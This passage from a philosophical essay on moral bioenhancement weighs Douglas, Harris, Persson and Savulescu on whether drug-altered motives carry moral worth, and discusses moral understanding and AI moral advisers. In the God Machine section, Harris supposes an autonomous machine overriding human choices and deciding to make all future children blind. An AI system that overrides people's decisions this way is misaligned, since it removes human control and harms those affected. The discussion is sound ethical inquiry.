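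Douglas accepts much of this. Too much love for one's family leads to favouritism, but a parent who felt none would be a bad parent. Intense envy spoils people, but a little can spur them to achieve something good. He makes an exception for xenophobia, because he doubts that it normally contributes anything to morality. The exception matters because even an imprecise intervention can hardly remove too much of a feeling that is nearly always bad. Anyone who increases sympathy, by contrast, has to know how much a person needs and what she will do with it.

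The people who control the tools may also have mistaken moral beliefs. Douglas gives the example of Heinrich Himmler, who thought that morality required exterminating the Jews and therefore suppressing sympathy for them. By his standards, a drug that deadened sympathy would have been a moral enhancer. In 1969 the Yale physiologist José Delgado published a book about controlling behaviour by electrically stimulating the brain. He had used the technique to stop a charging bull a few feet from him and to send a woman calmly playing the guitar into a sudden rage. He hoped to make people happier and less cruel, but within months other scientists were recommending brain stimulation to put down civil rights riots, and some later used it in attempts to "cure" homosexuality.

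Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who has written critically about human enhancement, has a narrower worry. Douglas reports that Agar thinks direct intervention may well succeed in people below the normal moral range, because their problem is often a single identifiable defect, like the deficient empathy of psychopaths. Raising someone above the normal range, however, would require changing several dispositions at once and keeping them in balance.

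The waiting list is a simple example of why balance is hard. Even with only two dispositions to adjust, Frances keeps to the queue only if the ratio of her sympathy to her fairness stays below one and a quarter times its original level. A real person also has loyalties, a temper, a fear of embarrassment and a wish to get home on time, and nobody knows the equivalent figures for these. Doctors can compare a psychopath with ordinary people, but there is no such model for someone who is meant to be better than nearly everyone, and people disagree about what that person would be like.

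Douglas answers that a risk of moral decline isn't a decisive objection. Almost any medical treatment does harm if doctors take it too far, and psychiatric drugs are especially imprecise ways to change something subtle. People conclude that doctors should be cautious and try to make the treatments more precise, not that nobody should take them. Douglas's survey adds that it should remain possible to reverse an intervention that misfires. He allows that Harris would have a stronger objection if attempts at direct enhancement *typically* made people worse, but showing this would take a detailed historical study, which nobody had done when he wrote. Delgado's experiments and the history of lobotomy would support Harris. Against them, Douglas mentions parents who punish small children for hurting others and praise them for sharing, and people with violent tempers who avoid situations that set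 them off. Both practices arguably change feelings directly, and neither has an especially bad record.

The comparison with psychiatry is reasonable, but a treatment can be reversed only if somebody notices that it has gone wrong. A depressed patient whose drug makes him worse usually feels worse, whereas Frances might feel after her dose that she had finally become a caring person. The participants who favoured one worker could still see that this was unfair, which is somewhat reassuring, since a person in that state might recognise her own lapses and ask to stop. Jenkins's results are less reassuring, because her participants' increased empathy affected the preferences they would use to judge what to do for the victim. It would therefore be safer for someone else to watch what Frances did with the list than to ask her how the treatment was going. Even if she stops taking the drug, the three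 children will already have waited longer for their operations.

Douglas defends only people who choose to try such a treatment on themselves. Persson and Savulescu have a much larger aim. They want to prevent catastrophes such as climate change, to which very many people contribute a little through ordinary moral failings. Most of its victims are far away or not yet born, and unreflective sympathy does least for such people. Prinz compares relying on empathy for such problems to watering one smouldering tree while ignoring the forest fire. A voter may care about the miners in her own town but hardly at all about people whom floods will drive out of their homes in eighty years. If her sympathy doubled, she would care more about both groups, and if she had been voting to keep the mine open for the miners' sake, she would still do so.

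## Whether right action produced by altered feelings has moral worth

Suppose George takes a drug that works as intended. He would once have hurried past a child who had fallen off her bicycle, but now he feels enough sympathy to stop, and stopping is right. Claim A is no objection here. But stronger moral motivation does not guarantee acting for the right reasons (Claim B), so George may or may not deserve moral credit for stopping.

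John Harris thinks that altering people's emotions can at most make them behave as a moral person would. He argues that being good means choosing, on the basis of evidence and argument, not to do wrong, rather than just happening to do no evil. He compares being moral with being scientific. Someone can make a scientific discovery by accident without doing science, because science is a matter of how people arrive at their results. Similarly, a drug might cause a person to do good things, but she would not be acting morally unless she chose them for reasons.

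*Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes a passage in which Harris says that people who claim to act morally must always be ready to defend what they do, and that "I just felt like it" would never be an adequate defence. He adds that people sometimes have a duty to hurt an attacker, even if they don't feel like it.

The comparison with science is a good one, but it counts against some drugs more than others. In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday to find that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and that the bacteria around it had died. The mould got there by chance, but Fleming was still doing science when he set out to discover what had killed the bacteria. A motive can likewise have an odd origin and still be a response to reasons. If someone asked George why he stopped, he could say that the child was hurt, which is a much better answer than that he felt like it.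 (Huck Finn, who is sure that he has done wrong, would fail Harris's test completely.)

In *Enhancing Moral Conformity and Enhancing Moral Worth*, Douglas (2013) takes Harris to worry that direct interventions are superficial, in that they might increase people's moral conformity but produce no deeper moral improvement, or less of it than argument and reflection do. Douglas considers whether this deeper improvement could be an increase in moral worth. He compares direct and deliberative means that increase conformity equally, so his analysis doesn't depend on how well any actual drug works.

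Douglas, Persson and Savulescu disagree with Harris about whether direct interventions can produce more than conformity, but neither side thinks that conformity alone makes anyone a better person. *Rage against the authority machines* points out that, on definitions of moral enhancement that concern motives, people do not become better moral agents merely by following norms or responding to rewards and punishments.

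### Brute and deliberative conformity

In three blog posts explaining Douglas's paper, the philosopher John Danaher describes two ways that conduct can conform to moral reasons. Conduct has *brute* conformity when it agrees with the moral reasons for it but the person does not reflect on those reasons. It has *deliberative* conformity when the person reflects on them and acts on that basis. If a gunman forces a man to give all his money to a deserving charity, the man's conduct has brute conformity. If he gives the same money to the same charity because he has read Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* and finds its arguments sound, his conduct has deliberative conformity.

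Danaher uses this distinction to argue generally that acts resulting from direct interventions have less moral worth than acts resulting from deliberative conformity. On this view, one act has more moral worth than another if the psychological process behind it deserves more praise. Direct interventions produce brute conformity, which deserves less praise than deliberative conformity.

The example of the gunman makes the premise about brute conformity look stronger than it is. The man at gunpoint doesn't deliberate about moral reasons, but he also doesn't act on any. The woman on the icy pavement doesn't deliberate either, so her conduct also counts as brute, yet she catches a man because he is falling. A person clearly loses credit when she acts for no moral reason, but it isn't clear that she loses it just because she doesn't deliberate.

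Douglas examines three more specific, Kant-inspired arguments that direct interventions do less for moral worth, and concludes that each fails. Danaher's posts present four arguments, about the motive of duty, the causal history of the act, effort and reliability.

### A doctor who disowns his aversion

The first argument is that an act earns moral praise only if the agent does it because morality requires it. On this argument, people who conform to morality after a direct intervention do not act from this motive, so their acts earn no moral praise.

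Douglas replies with the case of a doctor, whom Danaher calls Andrew in his retelling at IEET. Andrew works in a multiracial community, but he grew up in a racist household and has a deep emotional aversion to treating patients who aren't white. He knows the aversion is immoral but can't get rid of it. He hears of a new treatment and undergoes it. Doctors scan his brain, find the circuit responsible and disrupt it with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the head, and the aversion disappears.

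This treatment is imaginary, but magnetic brain stimulation is a real technique. IEET mentions experiments in which Young and colleagues used it to disrupt activity in the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain. Their subjects became less inclined to blame people who had meant to do harm but failed. So the technique can change moral judgement, though this change was not obviously an improvement.

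Andrew's treatment removed a feeling without giving him a moral motive, but he didn't need a new one. He already knew that he ought to treat all his patients and wanted to act on that knowledge, but his aversion got in the way. Now he can treat a patient because it is his duty, which is what Kant requires. A Kantian can therefore still hold that praise requires the motive of duty, but has to accept that people can act from that motive after a direct intervention.

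This reply works only because Andrew already had the motive. If he wanted more patients just for the money, losing his aversion would help him see more of them but wouldn't make him more praiseworthy.

Andrew's decision to have the treatment might also deserve praise. Kant thinks people have a duty to strive for moral perfection, which on Carter's reading includes cultivating the inclinations that help them behave morally. If Andrew went to the clinic because he thought he owed it to his patients, he acted from duty in going, even if the magnets had done nothing.

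### Causal history and effort

A critic might accept that Andrew ultimately acted from duty but object to how duty came to move him. Danaher considers two versions of this objection. The first is that a person's motivating reasons must originate in her, and the second is that the process leading to her act must be deliberative at every stage.

The requirement that reasons originate in the agent is hard to interpret. If she must be their ultimate source, and everything people do has earlier causes, then nobody meets the requirement. If the requirement is less strict, Andrew seems to meet it, since he decided to have the treatment. Danaher concludes that the objection counts at most against forcing people to have such treatments, which we already have reason not to do.

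Even this may concede too much to the objection. Nobody chooses her own upbringing, yet a woman whose parents taught her to notice when people are in trouble can deserve full credit for helping someone at forty. Suppose instead that she first began to notice such things because someone secretly drugged her coffee. That person would have wronged her. But if she then helped a neighbour because he was in trouble, it isn't clear why the wrong done to her should reduce the credit she deserves.

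A suggestion by Harris fits this view. According to Persson and Savulescu, he proposed a "radical feminization of men" as a means of moral improvement, and argued that it would not make men less free because there is no reason to think women are less free than men. If people who are gentle by nature are no less free for it, it is hard to see why people who become gentle later would be less free, or why their good acts would be less their own.

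The demand for deliberation at every stage would exclude much ordinary self-control. A judge who naps before passing sentence because she knows she is harsh when tired relies on something other than deliberation to improve her conduct. According to Specker and colleagues, the philosopher Russell Blackford warns against believing in a "spooky kind of autonomy all the way down", which people don't actually have. They also report Douglas's view that emotions like Andrew's aversion belong at best to a person's "brute" self, so removing them gives their true self more freedom. This may be too flattering to Andrew, since the aversion came from his own childhood, as some of his decency presumably did. But Andrew rejects the aversion and endorses the decency, which is enough for Douglas to answer the objection.

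The treatment may still look like a way of avoiding hard work. Douglas discusses this worry by comparing two people, David and Felix. David grew up in a loving family, in a society that encourages moral reflection, so he finds it fairly easy to work out what is right and do it. Felix grew up in a violent and bigoted family that regarded moral sensitivity as weakness, and his society was little better. He overcame this and now conforms to morality exactly as well as David. Many people would give Felix more credit. If more effort deserves more praise, and conforming to morality takes less effort after a direct intervention than through deliberation, then people who conform after an intervention deserve less praise.

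Philosophical Disquisitions' *Douglas on Moral Enhancement and Superficiality (Part Three)* (2013) gives two replies. One is that people can deserve high praise without much effort. We admire moral saints partly because they lack the weaknesses the rest of us struggle with. The other is that extra effort doesn't always earn extra praise. David could join the Ku Klux Klan, absorb as much of its bigotry as possible, and then work hard to rid himself of it. His good conduct would have taken far more effort, but nobody would think better of it. Douglas concludes that effort increases moral worth only when it is not gratuitous. Felix did not choose the obstacles he had to overcome, whereas David would have created his own. Someone who insists on improving herself by deliberation, when a direct intervention would work just as well, may be more like David.

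*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes a case in which a pill improves character as well as sustained effort does. Two women lose their tempers easily, hold petty grudges, and cheat on their taxes and their partners. One of them, Alison, turns down the pill and spends years reading, reflecting and practising altruism. The other is unwilling to make that effort and takes the pill, which gives her the same dispositions, attitudes and moral beliefs as Alison.

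We can admire Alison more without giving her more credit for her later acts. Suppose each woman forgives a debt because the debtor is ill and can't pay, and this fact moves them equally. Alison deserves credit for years of hard work that the other woman never did, but on either account of moral worth, they deserve the same credit for forgiving the debt. This conclusion relies on the stipulation that the pill makes its user as sensitive to moral reasons as Alison became. If a real pill did less, Alison's effort would not have been gratuitous.

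### The demand for reliability

The argument from reliability goes back to Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only while honesty is profitable. As Philosophical Disquisitions presents it, the argument is that an act deserves moral praise only if the process that produced it would also lead to right acts in other circumstances, and that direct interventions don't create such a process. For example, a drug that reduces violent impulses would usually improve people's conduct, but violence is sometimes necessary. In *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015), Harris describes a mother who may need to be capable of rage to protect her child from an attacker.

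Douglas has two answers. The first is that someone who regularly does the right thing may learn from it, as Aristotle thought, so a drug could begin a process that makes her more reliable later, though she would still be unreliable at first. The second is that a drug might remove what prevents a person from learning. For example, anger and self-love can stop someone from seeing the value of charity, and she might see it once they subsided. She might also fail to see it, but deliberation can fail too, since plenty of people read *The Life You Can Save* and give no more than before. Danaher calls this a draw, which is enough for Douglas because he has to show only that direct means are no worse than deliberation.

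Both answers rely on the premise that moral praise requires reliability, but anyone who would praise Markovits's dog-lover can reject it. Fearnley's more moderate requirement is reliability in normal circumstances. Even that would exclude many people who have never taken a drug, and Andrew might well meet it.

### Removing an obstacle and adding a feeling

Douglas's answers work best for people like Andrew, who lose a feeling that was stopping them from acting on reasons they already accepted. But Persson and Savulescu mostly want to strengthen good feelings. The debate often fails to distinguish these two kinds of intervention, although they affect moral worth in different ways.

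Suppose Andrew now treats a woman with chest pains whom he would once have sent to a colleague. On the features account, the right reasons are the facts that make an act right, so he deserves credit if he treats her because she is ill and needs help. On the rightness account, the act's rightness must move the agent, so he deserves credit if he treats her because he knows that it is right. The treatment that removed his aversion created neither motive. The aversion was never one of his reasons for treating anyone, so losing it can't have replaced a good reason with a bad one.

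The change in Andrew's feelings hasn't strengthened his concern for his patients either. That concern was too weak to overcome his aversion, but it is strong enough to move him now that the aversion is gone. If praise increases with the strength of moral concern, as Arpaly thinks, then his concern deserves no more praise than before. But he now does something right because of it, and he can get credit for that.

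Ritalin, a common treatment for attention deficit disorder, sometimes works in a similar way. In his debate with Harris, Savulescu calls it partly a moral enhancer because it helps impulsive children do what they already know is right. Harris agrees that it is valuable, but thinks it matters more as a cognitive enhancer. So he can't object to every drug that improves conduct by acting on the brain. A boy who has always known that hitting his sister hurts her can leave her alone for that reason if the drug gives him time to remember it.

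The same drug may remove an obstacle to acting on moral reasons for one person but not for another. Savulescu also mentions the offer of early parole to paedophiles who accept chemical castration, which reduces their sex drive. One man may have struggled against his desires for years because he knows what acting on them would do to a child. The drug helps him to act on that reason. Another may accept the drug only to get out of prison, and then leave children alone because he no longer has the desire. Both men now conform to morality in this respect, but only the first earns moral credit for it.

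Adding a feeling is more complicated. Hugh is a doctor who has no racial aversion but finds all his patients boring and goes home as early as he can. Suppose a drug makes treating people intensely pleasant for him. He begins to stay late and treats all his patients well, but he would enjoy it just as much if they were healthy, so the pleasure would move him whether or not he had reason to treat them. On both accounts he deserves no moral credit, because neither his patients' illness nor the rightness of treating them moves him.

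Suppose instead that the drug makes Hugh care about his patients' pain. He asks where it hurts and stops treatment when it is no longer needed. He refuses to perform an operation that would do more harm than good, even though the patient begs for it. He spends as much time with rude patients as with charming ones. The drug caused his concern, but that concern responds to the facts that make it right to treat people. On the features account, his actions have moral worth as long as he cares about his patients' pain for its own sake and not, for example, because their groans upset him.

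The rightness account requires more. Hugh may never have considered whether he ought to treat these people, and on Sliwa's view his action has moral worth only if he knew it was right and this knowledge helped to move him. On Singh's combined view, he would have to treat his patients because he took their pain to be a sufficient moral reason. A drug that affects only feelings cannot directly give him this knowledge or this judgment. But if it makes him care about other people's pain, he might well begin to think about what he owes them.

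Persson and Savulescu's weak-willed man falls between Andrew and Hugh. He already believes that he ought to help the global poor, and a drug gives him enough sympathy to do it. On the features account, he deserves credit if he now sends money because people are hungry. On the rightness account, he deserves credit only if his belief that he ought to help still influences what he does. A moderate dose might give him just enough sympathy to act on that belief. With a larger dose, he might send the money even if he thought it was wrong, so his belief would have little influence on his action.

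The distinction between removing an obstacle and adding a feeling is not always sharp. One could say that Andrew's treatment added an ease with all his patients, or that Hugh's drug removed his indifference. Moral worth depends on which considerations the person acts on afterwards, and these can be hard to identify. *What Do We Have to Lose?* raises an objection based on Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous person choose an act for its own sake. A mind-altering drug, or a room full of smells that encourage kindness, makes it harder to tell whether someone is choosing in this way. This is a real difficulty in knowing her reasons, but it doesn't show that she has none.

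### A mechanism that never intervenes

Persson and Savulescu describe a "freaky mechanism" to defend the idea that people can be unable to do wrong and still act freely. In the passage that Harris quotes, the mechanism sits in a person's brain and does nothing as long as she decides to do what is right. If she were about to decide on something wrong, it would irresistibly make her decide on the right thing instead. The example follows a pattern introduced by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise.

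Suppose Clara has such a mechanism in her brain. On Monday she sees that the coins belong to the girl and hands them over for that reason, so the mechanism does nothing. She could not have decided to keep a coin, but this played no part in her decision, and it would be odd to deny her credit because of it. On Tuesday her rent is due. She is about to keep a coin when the mechanism makes her decide to hand it over. The girl gets what she got on Monday, but Clara deserves no credit, because her worry about the rent had already outweighed her respect for what belongs to the girl.

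If this is correct, moral worth depends on the reasons a person actually acts on, and she need not have been able to act otherwise. The case also distinguishes moral worth from reliably doing the right thing, since the mechanism ensures that Clara gives the right change on both days, but she earns credit only on Monday. Fearnley could still think that the praise Clara deserves on Monday depends on how often she would act for the same reason without help. The mechanism would not make her do so more often, because it never gives her a better reason.

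Harris does not think these cases settle much about freedom. He considers it highly controversial whether they refute the principle that freedom requires alternative possibilities, and refers to John Locke's example of a man in a locked room. The man doesn't know the door is locked, and he stays because he wants to talk to the person with him. He stays voluntarily, but Locke denies that he is free to leave.

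Harris adds three examples. If the authorities secretly cancel someone's passport, that person has lost the freedom to travel even if they never try to use it. Some seriously ill people keep enough painkillers to end their lives if they need to. If someone secretly replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, these people would lose control over when they died, even if they never tried to take the pills. And if a machine wiped out Harris's Italian while he slept, he would be worse off even if he died before he had a reason to speak it.

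These examples are convincing about freedom, but they don't show that Clara's act on Monday lacks moral worth. Locke's man may stay because his companion is lonely, and his companion would still have reason to be grateful after learning that the door was locked. Clara may have a serious complaint against whoever put the mechanism in her brain and still deserve credit for what she did without its intervention.

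### The God Machine and the prevention of harm

Persson and Savulescu's God Machine would apply this mechanism to everyone, but only to prevent serious wrongdoing such as terrorist attacks. Persson and Savulescu think it would restrict freedom only slightly, because people would still decide everything else for themselves. It would not improve anyone's motives. If it stopped a man from planting a bomb on Friday, he might be just as eager to plant one on Saturday. So they deny that it would be a moral enhancement, but they still think it would be good.

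Harris thinks that Persson and Savulescu have retreated to talking about motivation. In 2008 they wanted a moral enhancement strong enough to *ensure* that nobody used weapons of mass destruction, and said that a safe and effective one should be compulsory. They reply that moral enhancement and the God Machine are different things. The God Machine does undermine freedom, they say, but it might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being.

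The case for the God Machine rests on the scale of the possible harm. Douglas reports that one of Persson and Savulescu's examples is a single trained person who creates a pathogen capable of wiping out humanity. If a machine stopped that person, the people it saved would have little reason to care that his motives were no better. His act also wouldn't lose any moral worth, since without the machine he would have committed mass murder. Locks and airport scanners also prevent wrongdoing without improving anyone's motives, and hardly anyone objects to them for that reason.

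Similar reasoning supports direct interventions to improve people's conduct. Douglas attributes to David DeGrazia the claim that direct moral enhancements would often be morally desirable. Douglas distinguishes desirability from moral worth, so this claim could be true even if people deserved little or no praise for their improved conduct.

In the debate, Harris agrees with Savulescu that there may be good reasons to make a moral enhancement compulsory if it is safe and effective, just as education is compulsory. They disagree about whether the available methods would be safe or effective. Harris doesn't argue that moral worth matters more than people's lives, but he denies that the God Machine would make the world better, calling it a "literally monstrous perversion" of moral enhancement. If being good consists in choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, then a machine that makes the choice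 for people does not make them good.

Harris also doubts that anyone could trust the machine. To recognise serious wrongdoing, it would have to think for itself, and its conclusions might be terrible. It might decide, for example, that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and ensure that all future children are born blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. Those children would never know what they had missed. This may be Harris's strongest objection, because it doesn't depend on moral worth, so even someone who cares only about preventing harm would have to take it seriously.

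An intervention reduces moral worth only if it replaces something that a person would have done for the right reasons. The God Machine would rarely do this, because it acts only when someone is about to do serious wrong, though it might occasionally stop a person who was about to change his mind anyway. A drug that everyone had to take would be different, because it would affect Clara as well as Dennis, the shopkeeper who cheated children until a camera went up over his till. Suppose it made honesty pleasant, the way Hugh's first drug made treating patients pleasant. Dennis would be honest without a camera, but Clara might start giving the exact change because she enjoyed it rather than because the coins belonged to the girl. Saving children a few coins would not justify that loss of moral worth, but most people would accept it to prevent an epidemic.

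## Moral understanding, and why it is not enough alone

Clara could explain to an assistant that the girl should get the exact change because the money belongs to the girl. She could then use the same explanation when a customer pays twice for one loaf. Philosophers call this ability moral understanding, and an honesty drug would not give it to Dennis. Several critics of direct intervention think it is what drugs fail to provide, and Harris sometimes writes as if someone who knows what is right needs nothing else.

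### Knowing what is right and understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills has given the best-known account of moral understanding. According to Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills thinks it consists of the abilities to give moral explanations, follow other people's, and draw moral conclusions. Someone who understands why an act is right can therefore say what makes it right and apply the explanation to a new case. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares moral understanding with understanding in physics, where a student may know a formula but not why it adds a quantity instead of subtracting it.

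Suppose Iris is minding Clara's shop and finds an unmarked envelope of cash on the counter. She calls a retired judge whose advice on such matters has always been sound. He tells her to lock the envelope in the safe and put a notice in the window, and she does this because she wants to do what is right. Her belief about what to do is true and she has good grounds for it, but she couldn't explain why it is true.

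The next day someone leaves behind a bag of fresh fish. Iris has to ring the judge again, but Clara would realise that the cash went into the safe because its owner would want it back. The owner of the fish would not want it back after a month, so she would ring that morning's customers instead.

Sliwa thinks Hills's account is too narrow. She argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to acquiring it. For example, a man who has nursed his dying mother may see at once that a cheerful visitor is upsetting another patient, but be unable to explain what the visitor is doing wrong. He would have little moral understanding by Hills's test but a good deal by Sliwa's. If Sliwa is right, people's past feelings may affect their moral understanding.

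### Advisers, human and artificial

Philosophers disagree about whether Iris's reliance on the judge lowers the moral worth of her act. On Sliwa's version of the rightness account, which requires knowledge that the act is right, Iris seems to deserve full credit. On the features account, she deserves less credit if her only reason was that the judge said so, because his saying so is not what makes it right to keep the cash safe.

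*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several explanations of why trusting other people's word on moral matters seems odd. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or people may be unable to pass it on by telling each other. Or people may have reasons not to rely on moral advice, because they should try to gain and use moral understanding or because relying on advice damages their character. Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas Iris merely has access to one (quoted in Altepeter, *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*).

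Robert Hopkins allows that Iris may gain moral knowledge from the judge but thinks she shouldn't use it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that, on his view, morality requires people to grasp for themselves why moral truths are true. If they act on someone else's word without that grasp, their actions lack moral worth.

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies to Hills. It accepts that advice provides knowledge at best, and that understanding is connected with virtue in a way that mere knowledge is not. But this shows only that relying on advice is often less than ideal, not that it is bad. Refusing reliable advice doesn't produce understanding either. If Iris hung up on the judge, she would still not understand why the cash should go in the safe, and she might put it in the till instead.

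This reply seems right about whether people should take advice. James, the judge whose racial aversion distorts his sentencing, would do well to accept a trusted colleague's view of a sentence even when he can't follow all her reasons. It would be strange to make the defendant serve two extra years so that James can exercise his own judgement.

Iris deserves moral credit for caring enough to ring, but less for the decision itself, which the judge made for her. If he had added that the owner would probably come back for the money, she could have acted for that reason herself. Hills's account allows people to learn an explanation from someone else, as long as they can then use it without asking again.

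*Rage against the authority machines* applies a similar distinction to artificial moral advisers, which are AI systems meant to help people make moral decisions. Suppose Sonja is wondering whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell her that it is raining, or he can point to the window so she sees the rain herself. She learns the same fact either way, but her knowledge depends on his word only if he tells her. Similarly, an "authority machine" would tell its users what to do, while an "inspiration machine" would prompt them to work it out.

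Some objections to authority machines concern their users. A driver who always follows a navigation app learns the streets more slowly than other drivers. Someone who always takes a machine's moral advice may likewise lose moral skills, and would be no better off than before if the machine stopped working. Robert Howell adds that acting on advice can be insincere, for example when someone becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend said it was right. Iskra Fileva thinks everyone owes it to others to take part in their community's moral reasoning, so those who merely defer are free-riding on everyone else's efforts.

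In one proposed design, users enter their values and the system recommends whatever those values support. This helps only people whose values are already sound, though it seems to respect the user's judgement. *Rage against the authority machines* favours the Socratic adviser that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed. This adviser would supply relevant facts, point out contradictions and vague concepts, and keep asking users for their reasons.

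A machine that asks questions can still act as an authority, though. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" may be an implied instruction. A machine can also have too little authority. Sonja laughs if a colleague who is always joking asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but she checks if a statistician asks. So users would have to take a Socratic adviser's questions seriously without treating them as answers.

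*Rage against the authority machines* defines moral enhancement, the Socratic adviser's goal, as an improvement in people's motivation, but the adviser's questions and explanations mostly improve understanding. After an hour with the adviser, a user might be able to explain why she should give more to charity and still give nothing.

### Tolstoy and the pill

If Iris lacks understanding because she took the judge's word, someone who has merely taken a drug may seem to have even less, since the judge at least told Iris what to do. Fabrice Jotterand argues that manipulating people's moral emotions may change their behaviour but doesn't provide "norms or values to guide one's behavioral response". Robert Sparrow similarly argues that a reader of Tolstoy arguably learns reasons to be less judgemental, whereas someone who takes a pill has "merely caused their sentiments to alter".

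This is a good objection to the idea that a drug could teach morality to someone who has never grasped why an act is right. It is weaker against a drug for George, who already knows that he should stop for an injured child and could explain why, but needs the motive to stop.

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu reply in *Moral neuroenhancement* (2017) by imagining someone who reads Tolstoy *while* taking a drug that makes the book's moral lessons clearer or more compelling. The book would supply the reasons, and the drug would help the reader learn from them.

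Earp and colleagues think such a drug would be most likely to be permissible if people used it alongside established forms of moral education, could reflect critically on any insight they had while taking it, and gave valid consent after researchers had thoroughly studied its risks and benefits. They don't claim that any existing drug meets these conditions, though they suggest that modafinil and methylphenidate might one day do so.

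The closest real examples that Earp and colleagues give come from religious ceremonies. In parts of the Amazon basin, people have long drunk ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew, as part of their instruction by a shaman. William Richards, writing about the hallucinogen psilocybin, similarly stresses that what people gain from it depends largely on their state of mind and surroundings. Earp and colleagues recommend research into such uses but do not recommend using the drugs.

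Their reply largely concedes Sparrow's point, since the reader still learns the reasons from Tolstoy. It also leaves the meaning of "more compelling" unclear. If a pill made Tolstoy's lessons more compelling only by making the reader more impressionable, it would make a racist pamphlet more compelling too. To improve her understanding, it would have to help her tell good reasons from bad ones. The second condition, on critical reflection, is meant to rule out such a pill, but it would be hard to show that a given drug met it.

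Douglas answers more directly that a drug might remove an emotion that stops someone from learning. Suppose a man flies into a rage whenever his sister mentions their mother's will. She has a good argument that he took more than his share, but he has never let her finish it. A drug that calmed him would contain no information about inheritance, yet he might listen to his sister for the first time and see that she was right. He could then explain why, and might recognise the same unfairness when his own children quarrelled over money.

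David Wasserman suggests, much as Aristotle did, that even if the drug doesn't improve people's moral understanding at first, they may gain it by behaving better. Once the drug makes Hugh care about his patients' pain, he might spend enough time with them to discover that the rude ones are often frightened, and that some want to hear the worst at once while others don't. He would learn this from the patients, but without the drug he wouldn't have stayed long enough. Sliwa's emphasis on first-hand experience supports this suggestion.

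But experience can also teach people the wrong lesson. If Frances moved one child up the waiting list every month, she would meet grateful parents each time. The children she pushed down would never know what she had done, so nobody would complain. After a year she might sincerely believe that a humane administrator bends the rules. Wasserman's suggestion is therefore most plausible where people hear from everyone their conduct affects, as Hugh does but Frances does not.

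### Whether knowing what is right is enough

In *How to be Good*, Harris considers someone who feels little sympathy for the global poor. He allows that this person may need help to feel more, but denies that the problem is moral. "I just have to know what's right", he writes, adding that he must also know he ought to do it. He calls enhancing sympathy "ethically otiose", meaning that it serves no ethical purpose.

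Persson and Savulescu think this sounds like Socrates' view that anyone who knows what is good will do it. The obvious difficulty is weakness of will. Harris recognises the problem but says it calls for something like "stiffening the sinews" and "summoning up the blood", phrases from Shakespeare's *Henry V*. Persson and Savulescu reply that these metaphors can only refer to stronger motivation, which is what they mean by moral enhancement.

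They are right that George's problem is not ignorance. He could explain why he should stop even while running for his bus. But he doesn't necessarily need more *sympathy*, because a stronger desire to do what he thinks right or a weaker desire to catch the bus would also make him stop. Sympathy can even cause weakness of will, as it does in Frances if she still believes that the children should wait their turn.

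Persson and Savulescu also mention people at the psychopathic end of the spectrum, who apparently feel no sympathy, though they may be "intellectually aware" that they ought to help. Persson and Savulescu conclude that these people need moral enhancement even more than the weak-willed do.

A psychopath with this awareness might fully understand why he ought to help and not care, in which case moral understanding can exist without any motive to act on it. Or he might know only that other people call it wrong not to help, as Iris knows only what the judge told her. If he fails to understand because he has never cared about anyone's pain, reasoning alone may not be enough even for understanding. Neither interpretation supports Harris's claim that one just has to know what is right.

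Some of this dispute depends on treating reason and emotion as rivals. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* argues that moral and cognitive abilities are intertwined. A longer attention span, for instance, may improve moral behaviour although it is not a specifically moral trait. A son who can follow his mother's story to the end is more likely to learn that she is lonely.

### Better reasoning and a stronger will

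Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, proposes *indirect* enhancement, which aims to make people more reliable at reaching the right beliefs, motives and actions without specifying what these are. *Direct* enhancement instead aims to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right. This differs from a direct intervention, which bypasses deliberation.

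Schaefer mainly worries that the people in charge of large programmes of direct enhancement may be wrong. Nearly everyone approves of altruism and justice, but people disagree about what justice is and how much altruism morality demands, so whoever designs the drug has to choose among these views. Following John Stuart Mill, Schaefer argues that a society needs dissent to discover its moral mistakes. He repeats Mill's example of Marcus Aurelius, a wise emperor who persecuted Christians because he thought society depended on a shared doctrine. A programme that made everyone's moral views more alike would leave fewer people to notice such a mistake.

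Schaefer, who also cites Hills, suggests that direct enhancement has the same fault as accepting moral testimony, because both bypass a person's own deliberation. He would instead improve people's logic, including their ability to spot contradictions in their own beliefs, give them a clearer grasp of moral concepts, and reduce biases such as giving too much weight to whatever confirms their existing opinions. Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, describes this as a probabilistic claim, since such processes tend towards good outcomes but don't give the best result in every case. He adds that one of the best ways to make people morally better may be to make them better philosophers.

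Better reasoning from bad premises can still lead to a terrible conclusion. Huck Finn's conclusion that he ought to turn Jim in follows from what he believes about property and stealing, and he would reach it faster if he were more logical. He might also notice that regarding Jim as property conflicts with treating him as a person, but he couldn't work out by logic alone which to give up, and everyone he knows would advise him to stop treating Jim as a person.

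Schaefer's proposal does somewhat better than this suggests, because the biases he wants to reduce include the tendency to adopt other people's absurd beliefs. Without that tendency, Huck might begin to doubt what his neighbours say about slavery. But some moral errors may not come from faulty reasoning. Schaefer accepts that basic intuitions may not be open to logical analysis. If Frances simply has the intuition that a child she has met matters more than one she hasn't, there may be no fallacy to correct.

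It would also be hard to tell whether indirect enhancement had worked. Schaefer admits that researchers couldn't check whether people's moral views had improved without relying on their own moral views, which would turn the programme into direct enhancement. They could check only whether people reasoned better, and a group that became more consistent but more cruel would pass that test.

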